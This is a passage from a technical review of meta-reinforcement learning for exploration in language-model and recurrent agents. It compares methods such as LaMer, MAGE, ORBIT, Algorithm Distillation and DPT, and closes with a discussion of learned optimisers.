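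The benefit also carried over to new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. Agents trained with LaMer completed 81.0% of the chores of one new kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents with ordinary training.

### What the ordinary agents could see

In the main comparison, the GiGPO agent couldn't see its earlier attempts. Training had also made its behaviour less varied, so it probably repeated many of its mistakes. In an appendix experiment, it got the same memory as LaMer. Its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0% in Webshop. The missing memory therefore explains about a third of LaMer's advantage in Sokoban, a quarter in MineSweeper and none in Webshop.

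Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit from later episodes, because LaMer's agent wrote reflections and acted on them throughout training, while the GiGPO agent never trained with a memory. A cleaner control would keep the three-episode trials and the memory but set the cross-episode discount to zero. The agent would still learn to use its memory in later episodes, but its first-episode actions would get no credit for rewards in those episodes.

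LaMer's lower first-attempt success in MineSweeper and Webshop seems to result from exploring, but LaMer also had a third as many first attempts to learn from, which could have the same effect. The method does not consistently lower first-attempt success. When Jiang and colleagues repeated two of the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer's first attempts succeeded more often than GiGPO's, by 17.6% to 5.9% in Sokoban and 47.7% to 39.1% in MineSweeper.

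### Varied attempts and deliberate exploration

Jiang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of exploration by measuring how varied the agents' attempts were. They sampled several attempts at each task, grouped the identical ones and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is highest when every attempt is different. The untrained model's attempts varied most, and LaMer preserved more of that variety than ordinary training did.

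An agent that varies its plans can succeed more often within three attempts without gathering any information. If it picks at random among plausible plans, it will sometimes choose a good one on the second attempt after learning nothing from the first. In Sokoban there is hardly anything to find out, since the agent sees the whole board and the prompt states the rules. A failed attempt can show that a plan doesn't work, but the agent could have worked that out before moving. The Sokoban gain is better described as learning to correct a plan than as learning to explore.

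MineSweeper and Webshop hide relevant facts, but an agent that is only trying to win uncovers many of them anyway. For example, a player who hits a mine learns where it is. Evidence of deliberate exploration would be a first-episode action that lowers the chance of immediate success but reveals more than the greedy action would. The entropy measure can't identify such actions.

Other work measures what agents find out. *Look Before You Leap* counts the checkpoints an agent has discovered in an environment, and *Clearing the Fog* subtracts wasteful exploration from effective exploration. For one earlier method that encouraged agents to explore, the wasteful part grew larger than the effective part, so an agent can explore more and still gather information less efficiently.

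The memory experiments in LaMer suggest another source for its gains. The figures are success within three attempts, in percent.

| What the agent remembers | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Without reflections, LaMer still gave early actions credit for later success, but it scored 34.8% in Sokoban, well below ordinary training. So this credit wasn't enough by itself. Reflections alone worked best in every environment tested, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to shorter and more focused guidance.

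Reflections are also unusually easy to reinforce. A reflection can only help in a later episode, but writing one doesn't reduce reward, so the outer loop doesn't discourage it. Much of what LaMer learns from later reward may therefore be how to write useful reflections after failing, rather than how to explore before failing.

### When a discount of 0.6 favours the greedy agent

Suppose a greedy attempt succeeds 40% of the time, independently of earlier ones. An agent can instead spend its first episode exploring, which gives up any chance of success there but raises the success rate of later attempts to 90%. A trial has three episodes and stops at the first success. With a reward of 1 for success and a cross-episode discount of $\gamma$, the two strategies are worth

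$$V_{\text{greedy}} = 0.4 + 0.6(0.4)\gamma + 0.6^2(0.4)\gamma^2, \qquad V_{\text{explore}} = 0.9\gamma + 0.1(0.9)\gamma^2$$

| Cross-episode discount | Greedy | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.596 | 0.572 |
| 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.990 |

At LaMer's default discount of 0.6, perfect training would produce the greedy agent. Exploring is the better strategy only when the discount is above about 0.64. The last row also gives the probability of succeeding within three attempts, which is the measure Jiang and colleagues report. An agent trained at 0.6 would have a 78% success rate instead of the 99% it could reach by exploring.

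Stopping the trial at the first success contributes to this result, because an agent that explores can collect the reward only once, however much it has learned. If the trial continued and every success counted, exploring would do better even at 0.6 (0.864 versus 0.784).

Cross-episode discounts around 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while larger ones such as 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the discount controls the balance between exploring and exploiting, which fits MineSweeper, where early information is valuable. But a cross-episode discount of 1 makes the training objective the same as the reported measure, apart from discounting within an episode. If a larger discount gives worse results, the cause must be the training process, perhaps because returns become noisier. The success of 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop suggests that those tests rarely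 require the agent to give up a good first attempt.

### MAGE: paying for improvement

*MAGE*, from March 2026, rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before. The first of three episodes earns $R_1$, and the next two earn $R_2 - R_1$ and $R_3 - R_2$, which adds up to $R_3$ if each difference counts once and there is no discount. The printed formula, however, counts distant improvements more than once. Writing $d_n$ for the difference earned in episode $n$, and leaving out discounting within episodes, a first-episode action gets

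$$G_1 = d_1 + \gamma(d_2 + \gamma d_3) + \gamma^2 d_3 = d_1 + \gamma d_2 + 2\gamma^2 d_3$$

The last difference counts twice. Without discounting, the total is $2R_3 - R_2$, so success in the second episode lowers the credit for actions in the first. The next table shows how much each episode's reward contributes to that credit in a trial that runs for all three episodes.

| Return | Discount | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ |
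|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Differences counted once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Differences counted once | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| MAGE as printed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| MAGE as printed | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 |

MAGE also uses a discount of 0.6. The printed formula puts most of the weight on the last episode, but only because it double-counts the differences. If it counted them once, this discount would give the first episode slightly more weight than the last, which is far from a pure final-episode objective. The code may not follow the formula exactly.

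Both versions favour exploring more strongly than LaMer's return does. If the trial in the earlier example runs for all three episodes, exploring scores 0.54 and being greedy scores 0.40 under both versions, a ratio of 1.35. Under LaMer's return, the ratio is 1.10.

In the MAGE paper's experiments with Qwen3-4B, MAGE did at least as well as GiGPO and LaMer on all five tests. Three of the results, expressed as percentage success rates, have surprising implications for LaMer.

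| Test | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |

In the MAGE experiments, LaMer does worse than GiGPO in Sokoban and Webshop, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. One difference between the set-ups is that the MAGE experiments let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues switched this mode off. Nobody has explained the conflict, but it suggests that the benefit of cross-episode credit depends heavily on the implementation.

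*MAGE* also compares three reward rules with the rest of the method unchanged. An agent with no credit from later episodes still improved from one attempt to the next, but ended at a lower average level. With LaMer's return, the agent almost matched MAGE in ALFWorld (89.8% against 91.4%) but gained only about 0.8 points in Webshop. Credit from later episodes therefore helped much more reliably as a reward for improvement than as a sum of rewards.

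According to *MAGE*, a slow start and a high finish in Sokoban confirm that the agent probes strategically. But the curve shows how often the agent has succeeded at least once in the first $k$ episodes, which can't fall as $k$ increases. Repeated attempts with some luck would also produce a rising curve.

Tic-tac-toe is a better test of probing, because the agent has to infer how its opponent plays from earlier games. Credit assignment was sensitive to which trials were compared, since a win may reflect a weak opponent rather than a good move. The agent's success rate was 67.2% when training compared trials against the same type of opponent, but fell to 54.7% when it mixed opponents in one comparison.

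### MR-Search and the effect of masking

Agents that answer questions by searching documents face a different problem, because nobody tells them whether an answer was right. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (also from March 2026) introduces MR-Search, in which the model searches, answers, reflects on its work and searches again. Training rewards each answer by comparing it with the known one. An episode's relative reward is its reward minus the average reward of other trials at the same episode. Each episode is credited with its own relative reward plus those of all later episodes, without a discount.

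This work includes the control that the main LaMer comparison lacks. With the discount set to zero, the agent kept its memory and its several attempts, but early episodes got no credit for later answers. For a model with about seven billion weights, average accuracy over seven sets of questions fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. The ordinary agent scored 42.1% in the main results and 43.5% in the table with this control, so credit from later episodes accounts for between half and nearly all of the gain.

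MR-Search can also mask exploration episodes, as E-RL² does. The MR-Search paper tests this by masking the first two episodes and counting the last two.

| Training | Average of seven question sets | ASearcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.1 | 36.9 |
| MR-Search, every episode counts | 46.0 | 41.3 |
| MR-Search, first two episodes masked | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Masking lowered accuracy on all seven standard sets but raised it on ASearcher, a set of artificial questions that need long searches. This would make sense if early answers help training on easy questions but distract from it on hard ones. The evidence is thin, though, because the differences are only about two points, with no error ranges, and the masked version seems to have used four episodes per trial instead of the default three.

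Credit from later episodes can raise accuracy without teaching the agent to sacrifice early reward. A thorough search in the first episode improves the first answer as well as the later ones. The MR-Search agent called the search engine more often than the ordinary agent, which is a useful kind of exploration, but the task offered no early reward for searching less.

### Credit within a single line of reasoning

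*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to a model working on a mathematics problem. It divides the model's reasoning into episodes, each ending where the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Trying an approach that fails then counts as exploration if it helps the model find the answer later.

Ordinary training rewards only the final answer and reinforces every stretch equally, much like a final-episode objective. Qu and colleagues examined an existing model that had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a model trained with such rewards. On problems with 41 to 45 stretches, its accuracy didn't rise steadily with each stretch and sometimes fell. Stopping the model earlier and taking a majority vote among several answers was often more accurate.

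Their remedy is a bonus for progress. If $J(c)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly when it has to answer at once, given the reasoning $c$ so far, then a new stretch $z$ earns

$$r_{\text{progress}} = J(c, z) - J(c)$$

In the reinforcement-learning version, the program interrupts the model after a random number of stretches of reasoning. It then has the model answer immediately in half of the samples and reason further in the other half. The bonus comes from comparing the two halves. A stretch can receive the bonus without containing a better answer, as long as it makes a right answer more likely.

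As with MAGE's differences, the intermediate terms cancel when these bonuses are added up, leaving the final probability of success minus the initial one. The bonuses identify which stretch helped, but they reward information only as far as the current model can use it immediately. If two stretches each find half of what a proof needs, the first may get no bonus, and only the reward for the final answer can reinforce it.

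The new method raised a small, heavily trained model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 54.5% to 55.9%, while ordinary reward raised it to 55.0%. It raised a second model's accuracy from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for ordinary reward. Qu and colleagues correctly describe this as two to three times the usual gain, but the difference between the methods is about one percentage point. The new method also needed about a third fewer tokens for similar performance. As in Sokoban, the model is searching among approaches it generates, not for a hidden fact about an environment.

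### Games the model has never trained on

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, ask whether a model can learn a general ability to explore. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack. They then test it on two others, a maze where the agent sees only its surroundings and Mastermind, where it has to guess a hidden code. A trial has three episodes, and its reward is the undiscounted number of successes. In the example with the 40% greedy agent, exploring earns 1.8 successes under this objective, compared with 1.2 for acting greedily.

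However, the credit is coarse because every action in a trial gets the same advantage. The outer loop therefore reinforces third-episode actions for a first-episode success that they can't have caused. Such credit still works, as the results for Qwen3-8B show.

| Measure | Untrained | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success in third episode | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind, success in third episode | 27% | 21% | 59% |
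| New maze positions in second episode, after one failure | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| New maze positions in third episode, after two failures | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

Lin and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that ORBIT learns to explore after failing. But most of the increase also appears with ordinary training, which gives no credit for later episodes. In the second episode, ordinary training adds about 2.5 new positions, and ORBIT adds only another 0.6. The agents also failed on different mazes, which makes the averages harder to compare.

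ORBIT's clearest advantage is in Mastermind, where ordinary training made the model worse. The agent gets only three guesses per episode, and every guess brings feedback, whether or not the agent chose it to gain information. The hard part is combining feedback from several episodes, so the result mostly shows that the agent uses information better.

The best hint that agents give up early success for later success comes from a larger model, with 14 billion weights. Its third-episode success rose further, while its first-episode success could drop. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may spend the first episode gathering information. But for this comparison they picked the version of each model with the best third-episode success, which could favour versions that happen to do poorly in the first episode.

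### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining doesn't supply competent exploitation, at least in LaMer's main tests. Before further training, Qwen3-4B solved 6.8% of Sokoban puzzles, 4.5% of MineSweeper boards and 1.4% of Webshop tasks on its first attempt. It also made poor use of its own experience, solving 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with reflections in memory and 12.9% without any memory.

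Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in untrained models. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, they gave six models records of earlier attempts and the rewards each attempt received. The models improved as the records grew, but flipping, randomising or removing the rewards made almost no difference. The models seem to have learned from the examples themselves, much as they would from any other examples in a prompt. An agent that responds so weakly to reward can't benefit much from exploring to find out which action is rewarded.

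Pretraining does help an agent acquire the missing skill quickly. A recurrent network has to learn its own way of encoding what it remembers, while a language model can write "the left corridor is a dead end" and act on it later. ORBIT needed only 100 updates to produce its gains. Learning the skill quickly probably shortens the period in which exploration brings no benefit because the agent can't use what it finds, and so eases the circular dependence that Liu and colleagues described.

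Pretraining also affects how a language model explores. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that semantic associations bias exploration, so the wording of the options can matter as well as their rewards. According to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), pretraining limits the outer loop, because the model concentrates on a few likely outputs and reinforcement learning mostly refines behaviour that the model already shows. If an unusual search never occurs in training, no return can reinforce it. The paper proposes having the model write down a strategy and then act on it, with measures to keep the strategies varied. The written strategy resembles MAESN's random input, which stays fixed for an episode.

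How varied a model's behavior is before training depends on the task. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that searched for information produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem before training, and training on task reward alone slightly increased the variety. Adding a novelty bonus brought no further gain, although a computer memory conflict ended that run at step 700 of 1,000.

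Pretraining does not reduce the other difficulty, that early rewards can discourage exploration, and may make it worse. If the greedy agent in the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%, it gives up more expected reward by using its first attempt to explore. Even at a discount of 0.9, being greedy then has a higher expected return than exploring (0.894 versus 0.883), although exploring would still raise the chance of success within three attempts from 94% to 99%. A more capable model therefore needs a discount closer to 1 before training will teach it to explore.

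## Which inner algorithms can training reach?

An outer loop may never learn to explore, even when the discount is close to 1 and exploring is the better strategy. A network's size and memory determine which exploration algorithms it can represent, but the ones it learns also depend on the trials it produces during training. In the longest bandit tasks Duan and colleagues tested, a network matched the Gittins method when trained to imitate it, but not when trained on reward.

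*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reachability" for how difficult it is for training to find a given algorithm. Nearly all training is local search, which improves a network by making small changes to its weights. An algorithm is reachable only if a series of these changes leads to it and performance rises along almost the whole path. Local search can therefore miss an excellent algorithm if the ones near it perform poorly.

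### Why never exploring can be a stable end point

The ten-pull bandit from the discussion of First-Explore is small enough to work this out. Always pulling the safe arm earns 5, and probing the other arm first earns $2.25 + 5.625r$, where $r$ is the probability that the agent uses the result on a later pull. If the agent probes with probability $q$ and otherwise stays with the safe arm, its expected reward is

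$$J(q,r) = 5 + q\,(5.625\,r - 2.75)$$

and the slopes that training can follow are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 5.625\,r - 2.75, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial r} = 5.625\,q$$

Suppose the agent never probes and $r$ is below 0.49. Probing slightly more often would lower its reward, and getting better at using probes would not change its reward, because there are no probes to use. No small change helps, so training stops at a reward of 5, although the same network could earn 7.875 with $q = r = 1$.

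Whether training reaches the best policy depends on where it starts. Suppose training moves $q$ and $r$ at rates equal to their slopes, and $r$ starts at zero. An agent that starts out probing 50% of the time drops to about 10% while $r$ climbs past the threshold, then probes more often again and reaches the best policy. An agent that starts at 40% stops probing when $r$ has reached only 0.21, and neither value changes after that.

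The bad end point lies on a flat stretch, where raising $r$ would neither lower nor improve the objective, so training does not push it up. Quite different remedies can therefore work. If an entropy term keeps $q$ at 0.05, the slope in $r$ is still 0.28, and $r$ keeps rising. DREAM raises $r$ another way, by using task labels to teach exploitation without relying on the agent's own discoveries.

The calculation leaves out noise and treats two probabilities as if they were the network's weights, so it shows only that such an end point can exist. Norman and Clune's treasure-room runs, in which RL² learned to stand still and kept doing so, appear to have reached one. But a finite run can't show whether training has reached a true end point or is still progressing extremely slowly.

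### Networks that reached the Bayes-optimal policy

On some problems, training finds the best algorithm. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 kinds of task for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. Each trial lasted 20 steps. Ten of the tasks involved prediction, such as giving the probability of heads before each toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits with a discount factor of 0.95 per pull.

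To compare behaviour on the prediction tasks, they showed the trained and optimal agents the same observations and added up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their predictions. Several policies can be equally good on bandit tasks, so there they compared total reward instead. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. The ten training runs for each task started out differently but converged on the same behaviour.

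Mikulik and colleagues also made a more ambitious comparison, of the agents' internal states. An optimal predictor of coin tosses needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. They trained a small additional network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's. The second agent could simulate the first if it produced the right output from the translated state.

The optimal agents simulated the trained networks well. The reverse simulation was less accurate, probably because the networks retained details that the optimal agents discarded. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a recurrent network in different states.

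For the bandits, the state comparison is weak evidence because untrained networks also did well on it. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The case for the bandits therefore rests mainly on reward, but an agent could explore too little and still earn close to the optimal reward. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, a purely greedy method earned as much as the Gittins index over ten pulls with five arms.

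These tasks also avoid the conditions in which exploration fails. In the prediction tasks, the network's predictions don't affect what it observes, so there is nothing to explore. In the bandits, a pull that reveals something useful can lead to reward on the next pull, and it gets 95% of full credit for that reward. A random agent has only about one chance in 524,000 of missing an arm in a 20-pull trial. In the calculation above, this means training starts with $q$ close to 1. In a treasure room, by contrast, the reward for exploring comes only in later episodes.

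Mikulik and colleagues state that the trained agent will be Bayes-optimal if the network can represent an optimal policy and training converges to it. They tested what happens when the first condition fails by replacing the recurrent network with one that saw only the last few steps, and performance dropped sharply. They didn't test a task in which the network could represent the optimal policy but training failed to find it.

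### The algorithm each training scheme favours

Even if the outer loop always found the best algorithm, which algorithm was best would depend on the training scheme. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises average return, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) shows that changes to the training procedure can produce agents that are sensitive to risk or behave differently when they recognise an unfamiliar situation. Schemes for training exploration similarly differ in which algorithm they favour.

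| Training scheme | Inner algorithm it favours | What the agent misses even if training succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | the whole-trial optimum, after discounting | information that pays off too late for the discount |
| E-RL² | free exploration, then exploitation | early reward worth more than the information |
| MAESN, PEARL | guess-and-test | information that lies off the route of every guess |
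| DREAM | recovery of task information, then exploitation | the most valuable facts, if there isn't time to learn everything |
| First-Explore | a fixed switch from exploration to exploitation | the chance to stop exploring after an early success |

Only RL²'s training objective targets the Bayes-optimal policy for total reward, and only without discounting. An RL² agent that never explores where exploring would increase total reward has therefore fallen short of its objective, whereas a PEARL agent that fails to explore, for example by walking past a map, may have learned exactly the behaviour its training favours.

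### Imitating an algorithm that explores

The outer loop can train exploration by supervised learning instead of discovering it through reward. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers networks that use their own history to improve at a task, with no change to their weights. It separates those trained by reinforcement from those trained by supervised learning. Supervised learning gives every action a target to copy, so the outer loop doesn't have to use later rewards to assign credit to actions in earlier episodes.

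Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, took their targets from another learning algorithm:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learns each training task separately, starting from scratch.
2. The program saves everything that happens, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones.
3. A transformer reads a stretch of this history that spans several episodes and learns to predict the next action.

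Writing $h_{t-1}$ for the history before step $t$ and $o_t$ for the current observation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{tasks}}\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The recorded agent keeps improving, so to predict the agent's next action accurately, the transformer must predict slightly better behaviour than the history contains. On a new task, the transformer takes the action it predicts, adds the result to its context and predicts again.

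Laskin and colleagues tested this on bandits, on rooms with invisible goals and on a 3D water maze. In the rooms, the distilled agent matched the final performance of RL², which had trained for a billion steps, and in the water maze it came within 13% of RL². A network trained only on expert episodes mostly failed to explore, because the experts already knew the solution and their episodes contained no searching to imitate.

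Another test filled the agent's context with episodes from a half-trained agent. The expert-trained network stayed roughly at that level of performance, while the distilled agent kept improving until it was close to optimal. This is good evidence that the distilled agent had learned how to improve as well as a set of good policies.

The bandit experiment shows most clearly what the agent inherits. During training, the odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95% of the time, and the test reversed this. RL² had adapted to the training tasks and did badly. The distilled agent had learned from UCB, which doesn't favor odd-numbered arms, and did nearly as well as UCB. The network type doesn't explain the difference, since RL² generally did no better with a transformer.

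Copying a known algorithm could help where early rewards discourage exploration. In Norman and Clune's bandit with a safe arm, a perfect copy of UCB would earn about twice as much reward as RL², because UCB tries uncertain arms by rule and doesn't have to learn that exploring increases reward. The copy would also share UCB's weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, the reward from the worst arm identifies the best one, but UCB has no rule for interpreting it that way.

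The transformer can learn faster than its teacher, however. Many of the teachers ran up to 100 copies in parallel, and the transformer learned from one copy's history at a time, so it needed far less experience to make the same progress. Keeping only every tenth episode of a single teacher's history also made the transformer learn faster than the teacher. Its final performance was slightly lower than the teacher's, although the teacher needed separate weights for every task.

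### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) dropped the teacher's learning history. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives recorded experience of a task and a current state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. The experience can come from random behaviour, but the designer has to supply an optimal policy for each training task to label the best actions.

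The trained model explores because it is uncertain, although the procedure has no explicit exploration component. Suppose the experience so far leaves a 70% chance that arm 1 is best and a 30% chance that arm 2 is. The prediction with the lowest expected error gives the arms these probabilities. An agent that samples its action from this prediction chooses arm 2 with 30% probability, as Thompson sampling would. Lee and colleagues prove that sampling from the model's predictions is equivalent to Thompson sampling if the model fits its training distribution perfectly.

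On five-armed bandits, DPT performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. It can also outperform the algorithm that collected its training data. In one test, the arms' rewards shared a hidden linear structure, and Thompson sampling collected the training data without using that structure. DPT learned the structure from the labels and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given it. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) also gives a theoretical argument that the algorithm DPT is trained to approximate doesn't depend on the one that collected its data.

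In a dark room with an invisible goal, DPT solved new tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation did and reached a higher return than RL². It did about as well when its optimal labels were replaced with labels from agents that had learned each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning. This still requires that an ordinary agent can solve each training task on its own.

Like Thompson sampling, DPT does not explore purely for information. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, the informative arm would never appear as a label, so a well-trained DPT would learn never to pull it, and more data would only reinforce this. The outer loop has no credit-assignment problem here because the training target contains no such exploration.

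Another weakness of the practical version of DPT is that, in tasks with many steps, it can change its guess in the middle of an episode because it samples each action separately. The version in the proof avoids this because it also takes the episode's earlier actions as input, which keeps later actions consistent with the same guess.

A recent test suggests that trained models only approximate the theory. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, derived two conditions that any true posterior sampler must meet:

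- Histories with the same relevant totals must lead to the same action probabilities. In a simple bandit, for instance, the order of the pulls mustn't matter.
- The model must not expect its own beliefs to drift. If it gives arm 1 a probability of 70% now, then its average probability after imagined future pulls, generated from its own predictions, must also be 70%.

DPT consistently failed the first condition. The second requires a model that can predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT that do, and these failed both conditions. The models failed even when they performed almost as well as Thompson sampling, and building order-independence into the network didn't prevent this. An agent can thus perform about as well as an algorithm without doing the same computation. A statistical test can also reject a model for small deviations, so these failures need not reduce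 reward much.

Most of this work uses small models trained from scratch. *Reward Is Enough* noted in mid-2025 that pretrained language models still couldn't compete with standard algorithms on bandits and often needed artificial help. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines the simplest use of such models, in which a model with fixed weights reads unedited records of its attempts and their rewards. Its subtitle describes this as closer to ordinary learning from examples in a prompt than to reinforcement learning. That fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that falsifying the rewards made almost no difference.

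### Learning a reward function over a lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, kept an ordinary policy-gradient learner inside the trial and trained the reward function it learns from. Each trial, which they call a lifetime, starts with a random policy and can last hundreds of episodes. A recurrent network with weights $\eta$ reads the whole history and hands out an artificial reward at every step. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ so that the learner collects more real reward over its lifetime:

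$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\,\big]$$

The last factor measures how the artificial reward has changed the learner's weights $\theta_t$, and $G_t^{\text{life}}$ is the real reward still to come in the lifetime.

This only moves the credit problem, because $G_t^{\text{life}}$ still has to connect an early action with reward many episodes later. Calculating the gradient through a whole lifetime would require differentiating through thousands of weight updates. Zheng and colleagues instead stopped after a few updates and trained a separate network, the lifetime value function, to predict the remaining reward. They found these predictions crucial for assigning credit across episodes.

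One of their grids has three objects whose rewards are fixed for a lifetime. Object A's reward is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. C is therefore a safe choice, worth 0.25 on average. Trying A instead earns 0.25 less on average, but an agent that knows both values and picks the better one earns about 0.15 more per later episode than one that always picks C. The learned reward led the agent to try both A and C and then return to the better one, and it discouraged visits to B throughout.

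When the outer loop counted only the current episode's reward, results were worse on this task and on two others that need exploration across episodes. Zheng and colleagues explain that this objective penalises an episode that ends at a bad object, even if the agent learns something from it. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, the comparison is direct evidence that credit across episodes matters.

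The random start probably also helps, because every new learner wanders at first and touches A by accident, whatever the outer loop has learned. The outer loop therefore keeps receiving data on the results of exploration, while an RL² agent can stop exploring permanently. The learner also has a working method of exploitation from the beginning, because policy gradients reinforce whatever the artificial reward favours.

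An agent trained on the learned reward also learns slowly, because it still uses policy gradients. RL² did better in a direct comparison, since it starts each trial already able to move around and reach objects. But the learned reward still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed what the movement actions did, added diagonal moves or replaced the learner with a Q-learning agent. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed actions.

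### Trials longer than those in training

An agent that has learned to explore well in short trials may do badly in longer ones, even if its training worked perfectly. In the two-episode version of the hidden-source task, searching doesn't increase the total reward, so the best policy stays with the known source, which is worth 6 per episode. Over ten episodes, an agent trained on this version would earn 60 by staying with the known source, whereas searching first would earn 90.

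Modest extensions beyond the training length can work: the networks of Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps and still behaved well over 30. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) examines a longer stretch. It compares two versions of an agent in a dark room, one trained on sequences of 300 steps (about 10 episodes) and the other on 1,500 (about 50). Cost is a separate measure of unsafe behaviour.

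| Training length | Return, episode 10 | Cost, episode 10 | Return, episode 50 | Cost, episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 1.148 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 2.384 | 0.980 | 0.617 |

The agent trained on short histories adapted better at first, then got worse as its history grew longer than any it had seen in training. The agent trained on long histories ended up performing almost twice as well. Both could read their last 1,500 steps in the test, so the first agent may have got worse because its network couldn't process such long inputs well. Limiting that agent to its last 300 steps would show whether the decline came from its strategy or from how it processed long histories.

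Algorithm Distillation avoids long inputs by showing its agents only a fixed number of recent steps. Laskin and colleagues ran these agents for 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms. A context of two to four episodes was enough for near-optimal learning, because an agent can do slightly better than in its recent episodes without remembering the earlier ones. A systematic search, however, requires a record of everything already tried. If a goal could be in any of 50 places and the agent tries one per episode, an agent that remembers only four episodes will soon return to places it has already ruled out.

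Language-model agents have been tested less on this point. Lin and colleagues limited their trials to three episodes so that the full history would fit in the model's context, and left longer trials to future work.

### What this implies for learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the broader possibility that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They describe RL² and the work of Wang and colleagues as the closest existing research had come to producing one.

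A simple model in their paper explains why varied tasks might favour such networks. Suppose training has a total amount $P$ of optimisation to spend on $N$ tasks that all need different behaviour. It can spend $f(x)$ of this on building an algorithm that contributes an amount $x$ to every task it meets, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the algorithm's contribution matters more. The model describes which networks would do best, not whether training can reach them. Hubinger and colleagues note that much of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Exploration is a small example of the same difficulty, since probing an arm is useless until the agent can use the result.

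An agent's failure to explore is therefore evidence about its training signal, and doesn't prove that its network couldn't hold an algorithm that explores. Duan and colleagues' imitation test showed this directly for bandits. A network that fails under one training scheme may succeed after imitation, with a temporary bonus or from a different starting point, so RL²'s failures in the treasure rooms don't show that networks of this kind can't learn to optimise.

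Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by how it computes its actions, so successful exploration doesn't prove that a network has become one. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, for example, a network could match the Bayes-optimal agent by counting each arm's successes and failures and applying a fixed rule to the counts, without searching through any plans.
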